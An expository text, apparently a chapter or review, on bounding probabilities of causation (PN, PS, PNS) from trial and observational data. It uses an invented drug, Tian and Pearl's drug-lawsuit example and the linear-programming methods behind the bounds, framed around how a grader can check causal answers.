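| Monotone selection | 0.45 to 0.90 | 0.30 to 0.65 | −0.20 to 0.60 |
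| Monotone response and selection | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.60 |
| Letter as instrument | 0.61 to 0.91 | 0.25 to 0.55 | 0.06 to 0.66 |
| Exogeneity | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trial found 0.70, 0.50 and 0.20. Every range in the table contains the true value, and all three exact answers are wrong.

Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility: the more a researcher assumes, the less credible the result. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), he describes it as a dilemma, since stronger assumptions also give more powerful conclusions. The law doesn't measure how credible a particular assumption is, so someone has to judge that from outside the data. For example, monotone response might be safe to assume for a vitamin but reckless for chemotherapy.

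He thinks researchers usually judge badly, because journals reward striking findings and the public wants simple advice. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), he examines possible reasons for reporting exact predictions on weak grounds and concludes that the practice has appeal in at most a few limited contexts. The practice leads to what he calls dueling certitudes, where experts make contradictory exact predictions because each has assumed something different. He also objects to the local average treatment effect, because he thinks researchers who use it are replacing a policy question they cannot credibly answer with one they can answer exactly. The effect's defenders, including Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, consider such research part of a "credibility revolution".

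The obvious complaint about worst-case bounds, that they are too wide to be useful, is older than Manski's work. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed a similarly cautious treatment of survey non-response in 1954, but Cochran later played it down because the possible errors were too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly describes Manski's bounds as often uninteresting in practice because they often cover zero. (For a yes-or-no outcome, they always do.) The textbook still considers the idea powerful when researchers combine it with other assumptions.

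Manski replies that a wide range is itself a finding. If the data and defensible assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should accept it and not pick a number inside it. He also sees the widest range as a starting point, because people who disagree about every further assumption can still agree on it. Molinari recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each shrinks the range, as the table above does.

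A range from −0.20 to 0.80 gives little guidance to someone deciding whether to take the drug. It is more useful to a grader, because a wide range never causes her to reject a true answer, though it does let more false ones through. In particular, the raw gap between people who chose the drug and people who declined it, here 0.60, always lies inside the worst-case range, since observational data alone cannot rule out that the two groups are alike. A grader who has no trial and makes no assumptions can therefore never catch a system that mistakes this correlation for an effect.

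### Necessity and sufficiency without a trial

The worst-case bounds exclude half of the conceivable average effects, but they exclude no value of the probability of necessity (PN). Among the 900 people who chose the drug and recovered, PN is the fraction who would have stayed ill without it. The study observed none of their untreated outcomes. PN is 0 if all of them would have recovered anyway and 1 if none would, and the study's data would be the same in both cases. The bounds also exclude no value of the probability of sufficiency (PS), because nobody saw any of the 700 decliners who stayed ill take the drug.

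Tian and Pearl state as a general result that observational data alone give PN and PS *vacuous bounds*, which run from 0 to 1 and rule nothing out. Assuming monotone response does not narrow them. Observational data do narrow the bounds on the average effect, because it depends partly on recorded outcomes, such as the choosers' recovery rate with the drug, while PN and PS depend only on outcomes missing from the records.

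PNS, the share of the whole population that the drug helps, equals 0.45 × PN + 0.35 × PS. It can therefore be as low as 0 and no higher than 0.80. It reaches 0.80 only if the drug caused every recovery among people who chose it and would have cured everyone who declined it and stayed ill.

Monotone selection, an assumption about who chooses the drug, can also give PN an upper limit. Under this assumption, at least 300 of the 1,000 people who chose the drug would have recovered without it. Only 100 of the 1,000 stayed ill, so at least 200 of those 300 must be among the 900 who recovered. PN is therefore at most 700 out of 900, or about 78%.

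Without such an assumption, a grader who has only the observational study can reject a claim that the drug raises the recovery rate by 85 points, or that 40% of people would recover if everyone took it. She cannot reject a PN of 1% or 99%. She can catch some contradictions by asking for PN and PNS together. For example, a system that puts PN at 20% and PNS at 70% must be wrong about at least one of them, because with PN at 20% the drug could help at most 44% of the population.

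## Bounds from a trial combined with observational data

Together, the trial and the observational data show that the drug caused between 22% and 33% of the recoveries among people who chose it, so the grader can reject both 1% and 99% as answers. Neither study alone limits this share (PN). In 2000, Tian and Pearl showed how to compute such intervals for PN, PS and PNS.

### Eight unknown shares

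The method sorts the population into eight groups by response type and by whether a person chooses the drug. Each group's share of the population has a three-digit label. The first digit is 1 if the group's members would recover with the drug, the second is 1 if they would recover without it, and the third is 1 if they choose it.

| | Always recovers | Helped | Harmed | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
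| Chose treatment | p111 | p101 | p011 | p001 |
| Declined treatment | p110 | p100 | p010 | p000 |

All eight shares must be zero or more, and they must add up to 1. The observational study supplies three more equations. For example, someone who chose the drug and recovered either always recovers or was helped, so those two shares add up to the first cell of the study:

p111 + p101 = P(x,y) = 0.45

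p011 + p001 = P(x,y') = 0.05

p110 + p010 = P(x',y) = 0.15

The fourth cell is whatever remains, so it adds nothing new. The trial supplies two equations, one for everyone who would recover with the drug and one for everyone who would recover without it:

p111 + p110 + p101 + p100 = P(y_x) = 0.7

p111 + p110 + p011 + p010 = P(y_x') = 0.5

In this notation, PNS is p101 + p100, PN is p101 / P(x,y), and PS is p100 / P(x',y').

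Finding the largest and smallest value of a sum under equations like these is called linear programming, and computers do it quickly. This case is easy to work out by hand. Six equations for eight unknowns leave two shares free, for instance p011 (choosers whom the drug harms) and p110 (decliners who always recover). p011 can range from 0 to 0.05, and p110 from 0 to 0.15. The equations then give p101 = 0.10 + p011 and p100 = 0.25 − p110, so PNS is 0.35 + p011 − p110. It ranges from 0.20, when p011 is 0 and p110 is 0.15, to 0.40, when p011 is 0.05 and p110 is 0.

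Alexander Balke had written a program that solves such problems with symbols in place of numbers, so it returns formulas that hold for any data. Tian and Pearl used it to produce or check their bounds. The bounds are sharp because the program searches over every population that fits the data.

The number of unknowns grows quickly with the number of treatments and outcomes, from 81 with three of each to 15,625 with five of each. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves that one general formula gives the sharp bounds for any number of treatments and outcomes, so there is no need to solve the full program.

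### The bounds on PN by hand

The limits on PN also follow from counting people. According to the trial, half the population would stay ill without the drug, which is 1,000 of the 2,000 people in the observational study. Of these, 700 declined the drug and stayed ill, so the other 300 must have chosen it. Anyone who recovered because of the drug is one of these 300, so the drug caused at most 300 of the 900 recoveries among people who chose it.

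The 100 choosers who stayed ill with the drug might also have stayed ill without it, in which case they are among the 300. All the other choosers recovered, so at least 200 of the 300 recovered because of the drug. PN is therefore between 200/900 and 300/900, or 0.222 and 0.333.

The same steps in symbols give limits on the share of people who took the drug, recovered and would not have recovered otherwise:

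P(y) − P(y_x') ≤ P(x, y, y'_x') ≤ P(y'_x') − P(x',y')

The upper limit starts with everyone who would stay ill untreated and subtracts the decliners who did stay ill. The lower limit also subtracts the choosers who stayed ill. This leaves P(y'_x') − P(y'), which is the same as P(y) − P(y_x'). Dividing by P(x,y) turns these shares of the population into limits on PN:

max(0, [P(y) − P(y_x')] / P(x,y)) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, [P(y'_x') − P(x',y')] / P(x,y))

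For PS, the count starts with the 500 decliners who, as the trial rate implies, would recover with the drug. At most 300 of those 500 recovered without the drug, so between 200 and 500 of the 700 decliners who stayed ill would have recovered with it. PS is therefore between 0.286 and 0.714:

max(0, [P(y_x) − P(y)] / P(x',y')) ≤ PS ≤ min(1, [P(y_x) − P(x,y)] / P(x',y'))

These limits settle a question that the trial left open. If a patient chose the drug and recovered, the probability that she would have recovered without it is at least two-thirds. An AI system that said the drug probably caused her recovery would therefore be wrong, and she could not persuade a civil court that the drug was more probably than not the cause.

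### From PN and PS to PNS

People who choose the treatment and benefit from it make up between 0.10 and 0.15 of the population, and people who decline it but would have benefited make up between 0.10 and 0.25. The two groups don't overlap, and the data allow any combination of values from the two ranges, so PNS, the sum of the two shares, can be anything from 0.20 to 0.40.

In general, each of the two groups has two candidates for its lower limit and two for its upper limit. Adding them in every possible pairing gives four candidates for each limit on PNS. In Tian and Pearl's bounds, PNS is at least the largest lower candidate and at most the smallest upper one:

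| Limit | Candidate | Invented drug |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | P(y_x) − P(y_x') | 0.2 |
| Lower | P(y) − P(y_x') | 0.1 |
| Lower | P(y_x) − P(y) | 0.1 |
| Upper | P(y_x) | 0.7 |
| Upper | P(y'_x') | 0.5 |
| Upper | P(x,y) + P(x',y') | 0.8 |
| Upper | P(x,y') + P(x',y) + P(y_x) − P(y_x') | 0.4 |

The last candidate for the upper bound requires both studies. The share helped equals the average effect plus the share harmed. The drug could harm only choosers who stayed ill and decliners who recovered, who together make up 0.20 of the population. The average effect is also 0.20, so the share helped is at most 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40.

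The next table shows two populations of 2,000 that reproduce all the data, one at each end of the interval.

| | Always recovers | Helped | Harmed | Never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNS = 0.20, choosers | 700 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| PNS = 0.20, decliners | 300 | 200 | 0 | 500 |
| PNS = 0.40, choosers | 600 | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| PNS = 0.40, decliners | 0 | 500 | 300 | 200 |

PN and PS gain the most from combining the studies:

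| Data | PNS | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational study | 0 to 0.80 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Trial | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Both | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.222 to 0.333 | 0.286 to 0.714 |

Even the modest narrowing of the PNS bounds can settle a decision. For someone who gives harm twice the weight of benefit, the total value of treating everyone is t − 0.3, where t is the share who recover whether or not they are treated. The trial alone did not show whether that total is positive. Both studies together put t between 0.3 and 0.5, so the total is between 0 and 0.2, and treating everyone is at least as good as treating no one.

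### What people's choices reveal

Although the observational study is badly confounded, combining it with the trial gives separate recovery rates for the two groups. Among choosers, 90% recover with the drug and 70% without it. Among decliners, the rates are 50% and 30%. The trial alone gives only the averages, 70% and 50%.

These separate rates rule out some populations that the trial allows. If the drug helped half of all people, the largest share the trial allows, nobody would stay ill both with and without it. But 700 decliners stayed ill without the drug, and only 500 decliners would recover with it, so at least 200 of those 700 would stay ill even with the drug.

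Suppose instead that 70% of the choosers and 50% of the decliners had recovered, exactly as in the trial. Shu and Li point out that if choices are unrelated to response types, the observational data can be calculated from the trial rates and the share of people who choose treatment, so they add no information. This is right for PNS, which would stay between 20% and 50%, but not for PN. The trial alone cannot show that people who choose the drug respond like everyone else. The observational data would show that 70% of choosers recover with the drug and 50% would recover without it, which puts PN between 29% and 71%.

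Confounding does not always narrow the PNS interval, either. As in the trial, the width of the interval within each group is the smallest of the group's four rates. This is 10% for choosers, the share who stay ill with the drug, and 30% for decliners, the share who would recover without it. Each group is half the population, so the combined width is 0.20, compared with 0.30 for the trial alone. If the same rate were smallest in both groups, the observational study would not narrow the interval. Suppose 80% of choosers and 40% of decliners had recovered. The 40-point gap between the groups would still be twice the true effect, but the bounds on PNS would remain 0.2 and 0.5.

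These bounds assume that both studies describe the same population. The observational study did not measure how many people who chose treatment would have recovered without it. Tian and Pearl justify taking this information from the trial by arguing that the overall untreated recovery rate must be the same in both studies because their participants come from the same population. CausalML, an open-source library that computes the three intervals from two data files, has a warning in its documentation that the bounds may be wrong if the samples do not represent the population.

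### How much an observational study usually adds

A company that has finished a trial may wonder whether an observational study is worth the cost. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data*, calculated how much it should expect the PNS interval to shrink. For the lower limit, they assume that the overall recovery rate in the observational study, P(y), is equally likely to take any value the trial allows. If m is the smallest of the four trial rates, the average rise is

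m² / min{P(y_x) + P(y_x'), P(y'_x) + P(y'_x')}

For the upper limit, they make the same assumption about P(x,y) + P(x',y'), the share of people who either took the treatment and recovered or did neither. The average fall is

m² / min{P(y_x) + P(y'_x'), P(y'_x) + P(y_x')}

For the invented drug, both formulas predict that the limit will move by 0.1125. The upper limit actually fell by 0.10, and the lower limit did not move. The expected gains are largest when half of people recover with the treatment and half recover without it. In that case, the trial alone puts PNS between 0 and 0.5, and the formulas predict that each limit will move by 0.25.

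But if both predictions held at once, the lower and upper limits would be equal on average. Since the lower limit can never exceed the upper one, every observational study would then have to give an exact value for PNS. That is unrealistic, so the two averages should not be added together. A single assumption about both limits gives a smaller gain. Suppose half the population chooses the treatment, and the choosers' recovery rates with and without it are independent and each equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The average width of the interval then falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. That would still be a large gain, but real choosers and decliners probably differ less than this assumption implies.

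Li and Pearl illustrate their formulas with an invented vaccine. In the trial, 53% of vaccinated people and 48% of unvaccinated people escape infection, so PNS is between 0.05 and 0.52. The company also records what 1,500 people do when they can choose. Of the 660 who choose the vaccine, 210 escape infection, compared with 90 of the 840 who decline it. These data narrow the bounds on PNS to 0.33 and 0.41. Li and Pearl conclude that the vaccine is effective because it protects at least a third of people.

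That conclusion leaves out the people whom the vaccine harms. The average effect is only 5 points, so if the vaccine protects 33% to 41% of people, it must cause infection in 28% to 36%. The vaccine lowers the share who escape infection from 95% to 32% among choosers and raises it from 11% to 70% among decliners. A real vaccine like this is hard to imagine, but the lower limit on PNS rises only when a treatment helps one group on average and harms the other. If it helps both groups on average, as the invented drug does, the lower limit stays at the average effect and only the upper limit can move.

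When a trial rate is close to 0 or 1, the interval from the trial is already narrow, so adding observational data can narrow it only a little. Li and Pearl give the example of a car dealer whose trial puts PNS for a discount between 0 and 0.1. They expect an observational study to raise the lower limit by only 0.01 and advise against doing one.

In another of their examples, the observational study changes the decision. The dealer values each customer whom a discount persuades to buy at $1,500. He loses $800 on each customer who would have bought anyway and $2,000 on each customer whom the discount puts off. The trial alone does not show whether sending everyone a discount would make or lose money. Adding the observational study shows that it would lose between $20 and $71 per customer, so the dealer should not send it.

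These calculations treat all the rates as exact, although Li, Mao and Pearl (2022) found in simulations that bounds estimated from a few hundred people per study can be far off.

### A lawsuit over a drug

Tian and Pearl's best-known example is an imaginary lawsuit. Mr. A took a drug to relieve a symptom of his disease and died. The plaintiff claims that the drug killed him. The manufacturer points to a trial in which the drug barely raised the death rate. The plaintiff replies that the trial describes all patients, while Mr. A chose the drug himself and died after taking it. The plaintiff therefore presents observational data, which the manufacturer calls biased because incurable patients might be especially likely to take a drug that eases their symptoms.

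In this example, y means death. The figures are for 1,000 people in each column.

| | Trial, drug | Trial, no drug | Chose drug | Declined drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survived | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

Neither study looks bad for the manufacturer. In the trial, the death rate was 0.016 in the treated group and 0.014 in the untreated group, so the excess-risk ratio (the difference as a share of the treated group's rate) is (0.016 − 0.014)/0.016, or 12.5%. In the observational study, people who declined the drug were fourteen times as likely to die as people who chose it.

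Together, the studies show that the drug killed Mr. A. At the trial's untreated death rate of 1.4%, 28 of the 2,000 people in the observational study would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 people who declined the drug and died account for all of these deaths. Everyone who took the drug would therefore have survived without it, including the two who died. The formula gives the same answer, since the lower limit on PN is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1.

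The manufacturer was right that the observational data were confounded, but wrong about the direction. Patients who would have died with or without the drug avoided it, which made the drug look safe in the observational study. This also meant that any patient who chose the drug and died would have survived without it.

Tian and Pearl say they contrived these numbers to show how useful the bounds can be. The verdict is extremely sensitive to small changes in them. If 15 of the untreated trial patients had died instead of 14, two choosers could have been among those who would die anyway, and the lower limit on PN would drop from 100% to 0. A real court would need very large studies before relying on such a result.

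In the conference version of the paper, Tian and Pearl add a Mr. B, who declined the drug, survived, and now wants to take it for pain. Only 0.2% of the people who chose the drug died, which seems like a small risk to him. The usual advice would be to ignore that figure and use the trial's death rate of 1.6%. Tian and Pearl argue that neither number applies to him, because neither study tested the drug on people who, like him, had declined it and survived.

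Mr. B's risk is PS. If everyone took the drug, the trial's 1.6% death rate implies that 32 of the 2,000 people would die. Two of those are choosers, so 30 are decliners. At most 28 of these 30 also died without the drug, so between 2 and 30 of the 972 decliners who survived would have died with it. His risk is therefore between 0.2% and 3.1%, and could be almost twice the trial's 1.6%. This assumes that his susceptibility to the drug has not changed since the study, which Tian and Pearl consider reasonable for a patient's genes and physique but less so for an economy. Giving the drug to a random sample of people like him would measure his risk more directly.

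### When choosers and decliners respond alike

Often no trial is available. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), which American judges use, explains that exposing people to a suspected poison in an experiment would be unethical. Studies of harmful substances in humans are therefore observational, except those of medicines whose expected benefits outweigh their risks. A court has to add an assumption to get any limit on PN from observational studies.

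The usual one is exogeneity, which lets the observed rates stand in for trial rates. Tian and Pearl show that the bounds then become

max[0, P(y|x) − P(y|x')] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(y|x), P(y'|x')]

Here P(y|x) is the observed rate among people who took the treatment, and P(y|x') is the rate among those who did not. Dividing both limits by P(y|x) gives the bounds on PN, and dividing them by P(y'|x') gives the bounds on PS.

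The lower limit on PN is then 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the *relative risk*, the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among the unexposed. Suppose 30 of 1,000 exposed workers and 10 of 1,000 unexposed workers develop a disease, so RR is 3. If the two groups would respond alike, about 10 of the exposed workers would have fallen ill without the exposure. The exposure therefore caused at least 20 of the 30 cases, or 67%. When RR is above 2, the exposure caused more than half of the cases among exposed people.

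Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, describe how some American courts have turned this reasoning into a rule of thumb. If studies show that an exposure more than doubles the rate of a disease, these courts consider it more probable than not that the exposure caused the disease in a similar plaintiff, and they let a jury decide the case. Some courts require a relative risk above 2, while others accept that a plaintiff can prove causation with a relative risk of 2 or less.

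The mathematics supports those who accept lower figures, because 1 − 1/RR is only a lower limit on PN. It equals PN if the exposure never prevents the disease. If the exposure does prevent some cases, it must cause more of the cases that do occur to produce the same overall rate. For people assigned to the invented drug in the trial, RR is 1.4 and the lower limit is 29%, but PN could be as high as 71%. When the relative risk is below 2, the recovery or disease rates alone do not prove the plaintiff's case, but they do not show that it is probably false either. Tian and Pearl therefore call the rule a conservative reading of "more probable than not", provided there is no confounding.

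Green and colleagues stress that the rule requires a genuine causal relationship and a reliable estimate of its size, and complain that some courts have confused association with causation. The invented drug shows how badly the rule can fail. In the observational study, 90% of choosers and 30% of decliners recovered, so RR is 3. Under exogeneity, PN would be between 67% and 78%, and a court would credit the drug with a chooser's recovery. But the trial shows that PN is at most 33%. A grader who assumed exogeneity would accept only answers between 67% and 78%, all of which the trial rules out.

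Tian and Pearl show how trial data can correct the figure. The lower limit on PN, when it is not negative, is

(1 − 1/RR) + [P(y|x') − P(y_x')] / P(x,y)

For the invented drug, this is 0.667 − 0.444 = 0.222. The second term can be much larger than the confounding that causes it, because its denominator, P(x,y), may be tiny. In Mr. A's case, the death rate among people who declined the drug was only 1.4 percentage points above the trial's untreated rate, but the correction is 14, which raises the uncorrected figure from −13 to 1. RR was far below 2 in both studies, so a court that followed the rule would have rejected the claim, even though the data proved it with certainty.

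Some statisticians doubt that population figures should decide an individual's case. David Freedman and Philip Stark, who examined a claim that a swine flu vaccine had caused a plaintiff's illness, objected that population studies cannot account for everything specific to that person. Tian and Pearl reply that if a court took every detail into account, PN would always be 0 or 1. They take "more probable than not" to mean that a court should use the most specific facts for which reliable data exist. That rule seems sensible for a court, but it makes the answer depend on which facts someone has recorded. With the invented drug, PN could exceed 50% for a treated patient who recovered in the trial, but not for one who chose the drug herself and recovered.

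## Narrowing the range with assumptions, and computing it in larger problems

Even with both studies, the share of people whom the invented drug helps could be anything from 20% to 40%. Narrowing the range without more data requires an assumption that rules out some of the populations that fit the data. If the assumption is false, it may rule out the real population, and a grader who relies on the narrower range may then mark correct answers wrong.

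### If the drug never harms anyone

The best-known assumption, monotonicity, removes every population in which the drug harms anyone, so p011 and p010 (the choosers and decliners it harms) are both zero. PN, PS and PNS then each have a single value, the lower end of the interval from both studies:

PN = [P(y) − P(y_x')] / P(x,y) = 200/900 = 0.222

PS = [P(y_x) − P(y)] / P(x',y') = 200/700 = 0.286

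PNS = P(y_x) − P(y_x') = 400/2,000 = 0.20

The share helped minus the share harmed is always 0.20, so the drug helps the fewest people when it harms nobody.

The three exact values depend on monotonicity, the assumption that the drug harms no one. In the earlier population of 2,000 in which the drug harms 290 people, PN is 30%, PS is 60% and PNS is 34.5%. If that were the real population, a grader who assumed monotonicity would reject all three correct answers. Her marks would partly measure whether a system shares her assumption. That is fair if the question says to assume monotonicity. If it doesn't, no one can prove that a system is wrong to put PN at 30%.

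### Data that refute monotonicity

Sometimes the data prove that a treatment harms someone. If the drug harmed nobody, everyone who recovered in the observational study would also recover with the drug, so the recovery rate in that study could not be higher than the trial's treated rate. Everyone who would recover without the drug would also recover whatever she chose, so the rate could not be lower than the trial's untreated rate either:

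P(y_x') ≤ P(y) ≤ P(y_x)

The invented drug passes, since 0.5 ≤ 0.6 ≤ 0.7. The drug in Mueller and Pearl's main example fails for men, because 70% of them survived when they could choose whether to take it, compared with 49% of men given it in the trial.

Xie and Li's *On the Tightness of Bounds for Probabilities of Causation* constructs a population at each end of the PNS interval. When both inequalities hold, the treatment harms nobody in the population at the lower end. Monotonicity is therefore compatible with any data that satisfy both inequalities, and no further test of the same data could refute it.

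Passing does not confirm monotonicity, because a drug that harms some people still passes if it helps more people than it harms among both choosers and decliners. The invented drug's data are consistent with it harming anywhere from 0 to 400 people in a population of 2,000.

A grader who thinks harm is rare but not impossible can instead assume a cap on it. If the drug harms at most 5% of people, PNS is between 0.20 and 0.25, and PS is at most 0.429. The upper limit on PN stays at 0.333, because the people harmed could be exactly the 100 choosers who stayed ill. PN is therefore not necessarily close to 0.222, even if monotonicity is nearly true.

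### Splitting patients by severity

Researchers usually record more than treatment and outcome. Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, use this extra information by calculating the bounds separately for each group of patients, such as each age group, and then averaging them, weighted by group size.

Suppose half the people in the invented trial had a mild form of the disease and half had a severe form:

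| | Recover with drug | Recover without drug | Share helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 95% | 85% | 10% to 15% |
| Severe | 45% | 15% | 30% to 45% |
| Everyone | 70% | 50% | 20% to 30% |

The drug can help at most 15% of mild patients, because only 15% would stay ill without it. It can help at most 45% of severe patients, because only 45% recover with it. The two limits average 30%. Without the split, the trial's upper limit was 50%, which would require the drug to cure everyone who would otherwise stay ill. That is impossible, because 85% of severe patients would stay ill without the drug and only 45% recover with it.

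The observational study had already lowered the upper limit to 40%, so the split lowers it by another 10 points, even if nobody recorded severity in that study. The upper limit on PS falls from 0.714 to 0.571, and the interval for PN does not change.

Averaged bounds apply only to someone whose group is unknown. If a patient knows that her case is mild, the chance that the drug would help her is between 10% and 15%, which is below the interval for everyone. *Causes of Effects* (Mueller, Li and Pearl, 2021) gives a more extreme example, with a vaccine and two equally large ancestry groups. In the first group, 75% survive with the vaccine and 20% without it. In the second, 25% survive with it and 60% without it. PNS for the whole population is between 0.1 and 0.5 if ancestry is ignored, and using ancestry raises the lower limit to 0.275. But PNS is between 0.55 and 0.75 in the first group and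 between 0 and 0.25 in the second, so neither group's interval overlaps the narrower one for the whole population.

The vaccine example also shows that splitting the data into groups makes the test of monotonicity stricter. Over the whole population, the vaccine raises survival from 40% to 50%, which is consistent with it harming no one. But in the second group it lowers survival by 35 points, so it must kill some people.

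The groups must not depend on the treatment. Kuroki and Cai also allow groups based on intermediate variables, which the treatment affects, but Mueller and colleagues exclude them from their general bounds, which is safer. Suppose a grader sorts trial patients by whether they had a fever on the third day. The treated patients in the fever group are people who get a fever with the drug, while the untreated ones get a fever without it. These may be different people, so the difference in their recovery rates is not the drug's effect on either group.

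If there is no trial, splitting the data requires a much stronger assumption. Mueller and colleagues describe a drug whose manufacturer points out that 68% of the patients who took it recovered, compared with 54% of those who did not. The figures by sex look very different:

| | Took the drug, recovered | Did not take it, recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1 of 110 | 13 of 120 |
| Men | 313 of 354 | 114 of 116 |

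Both sexes did worse with the drug. It looked good overall because men recovered more often and were also more likely to take it. If sex is the only thing that affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, the drug can help at most 1.7% of men, since only 2 of the 116 untreated men stayed ill, and at most 0.9% of women. PNS is therefore at most 1.5%, which casts serious doubt on the manufacturer's claim. A calculation that uses sex only to estimate the two overall recovery rates gives an upper limit of 29.7%. If sicker men were more likely to take the drug, the limit of 1.5% could be wrong.

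### Knowing part of the causal diagram

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A missing arrow is a claim that there is no direct effect, and such claims can narrow a range.

Mueller and colleagues give an example in which a drug can affect recovery only through inflammation. Inflammation occurs in 10% of patients with the drug and 10% without it, and the recovery rate is 50% both among patients with inflammation and among those without it. The recovery rates alone allow a PNS of up to 0.5. But the drug can change the outcome only for patients whose inflammation it changes. It causes inflammation in at most 10% of patients and prevents it in at most 10%, and it can bring about recovery in at most half of each group. PNS is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. This limit assumes that the drug has no direct effect on recovery and that nothing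 unmeasured affects both inflammation and recovery.

People rarely know the complete causal diagram. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (Xie and Li, 2026) turns whatever is known into constraints on the unknown shares. For example, one report might give trial results by age and another by sex, with no figures for older women or younger men. Each report adds equations, and the computer searches for populations that satisfy them all.

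In simulations with six such variables, the PNS interval had an average width of 0.397 with none of them, 0.325 with the most useful one, and 0.317 with all six reported separately. Most of the narrowing therefore came from the most useful variable. Random populations may not resemble real ones, but the result suggests that a long list of separate tables wouldn't help a grader much.

Someone who does not trust any diagram can still state a causal order, which specifies only which variables come before others. Rossetto and Antonucci (2026) point out in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* that a question often implies such an order. For example, asking how the drug affects recovery presupposes that the drug comes before recovery. For PNS the method adds nothing new, since it returns Tian and Pearl's bounds, but it is more useful for questions that involve a third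 variable.

One example uses records of applicants to the University of California, Berkeley. The question is how male applicants' admission rate would have changed if they had been women but had applied to the same departments. A standard diagram from research on fairness gives an exact answer, a rise of 4.3 percentage points. Assuming only the order (sex, then department, then admission) allows anything from a fall of 69 points to a rise of 69. This range rules out little, but it shows how much of the exact answer comes from the diagram. An examiner who accepts only 4.3 is testing whether a system would draw the same diagram.

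Rossetto and Antonucci also prove that if a grader has only observational data and an order, variables the question does not mention cannot narrow the range. Severity narrowed the range for the invented drug because the trial reported separate results for each level of severity.

### More than two treatments or outcomes

With more treatments, one question can involve three or more potential outcomes of the same person. In a 2024 paper, Li and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect*, imagine an elderly cancer patient choosing between surgery, chemotherapy and radiation. He asks for the probability that surgery would kill him, chemotherapy would do nothing and radiation would cure him. The trial assigns 300 patients to each treatment, and in the observational study another 900 choose for themselves:

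| | Surgery | Chemotherapy | Radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial: no effect | 80 | 184 | 87 |
| Trial: cured | 7 | 29 | 189 |
| Trial: died | 213 | 87 | 24 |
| Own choice: no effect | 238 | 10 | 147 |
| Own choice: cured | 20 | 77 | 72 |
| Own choice: died | 7 | 259 | 70 |

Anyone who fits the patient's description must have had the matching result with the treatment he chose. Only 7 + 10 + 72 = 89 of the 900 did, so the probability is at most 9.9%.

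The lower limit starts with the 72 people who chose radiation and were cured. At the trial's rates, 261 of the 900 would survive surgery. Of these, 258 chose surgery, which leaves 3 who chose another treatment. Chemotherapy would cure or kill 348 of the 900, 336 of whom chose it, which leaves 12 who didn't. Even if all 15 of these people were among the 72, the other 57 would fit the description. The probability is therefore between 57/900 and 89/900, or 6.3% and 9.9%, and each end is reached in some possible population.

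Li and Pearl give a range of 0 to 9.9%. They build the bounds for three potential outcomes from the bounds for two, and they acknowledge that this can make the range too wide. A grader who used their range would accept 3%, which is an impossible answer.

They also conclude that the patient should not consider radiation, which does not follow. In the trial, radiation cured 63% of patients and killed 8%, by far the best results of the three treatments. The probability in question is low because it requires a specific result from all three at once.

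Shu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, derived formulas that give the bounds without building them up in stages. For the cancer patient, their lower limit is also 57/900. In their example of customers' reactions to three soft drinks, the new formula raises the lower limit from 0.428 to 0.509, so an answer of 0.45 would pass under the old bounds but fail under the new ones. Shu, Wang and Li say their bounds are sharp for any number of treatments and outcomes, while Xie and Li, in the paper on tightness, still describe this as unknown. Shu and Li's later proof of a general formula should settle the question. In small cases, a grader can check any formula against a linear program.

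With m treatments and n outcomes, the plain program has m × n^m unknown shares, because each person has one of n outcomes under each of the m treatments and also chooses one treatment. Ten treatments and ten outcomes give 100 billion unknown shares. Extra variables have a similar effect. The Berkeley example has only two sexes, six departments and two admission results, but 294,912 combinations of choices and responses.

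Many of these combinations do not need separate unknowns. If a grader has only the observational study of the invented drug, the program can treat choosers who stayed ill as one group. They were either harmed or would never have recovered, but neither type counts toward PNS and their records look the same. Rossetto and Antonucci merge combinations in this way and reduce the 294,912 unknowns to 60 without changing the bounds. Trial results and independence assumptions require finer distinctions, which make the program larger again. With the strongest set of assumptions in the Berkeley example, none of the combinations can be merged.

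### When a linear program is enough

The program for the invented drug is linear because it only adds up unknown shares. A more detailed diagram can require multiplying them. Suppose again that a drug affects recovery only through inflammation, that a hidden factor affects both who takes the drug and who gets inflammation, and that everything else that affects recovery is independent of that factor. The share of people with a particular inflammation response and a particular recovery response is then the product of two unknown shares. Products like this can give a problem several local optima, which are solutions at least as good as any nearby but not necessarily the best overall.

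Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, worked out when this difficulty can be avoided. The result covers variables with a finite number of values, sorted into groups linked by hidden common causes, with at most two such causes in each group. Within those limits, the paper gives conditions on the diagram and the question that hold exactly when a single linear program gives the sharp bounds for every data set in which all combinations of values occur.

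Whether the bounds can be computed with a linear program depends on the question as well as the diagram. In the inflammation example, bounding the drug's average effect requires only the recovery rate at each level of inflammation, which the data provide. In Bellot's numerical version, a linear program puts the effect between −0.08 and 0.12. PNS depends on how the same person would fare both with and without inflammation, which nobody can observe, so the program has to multiply unknown shares and is no longer linear.

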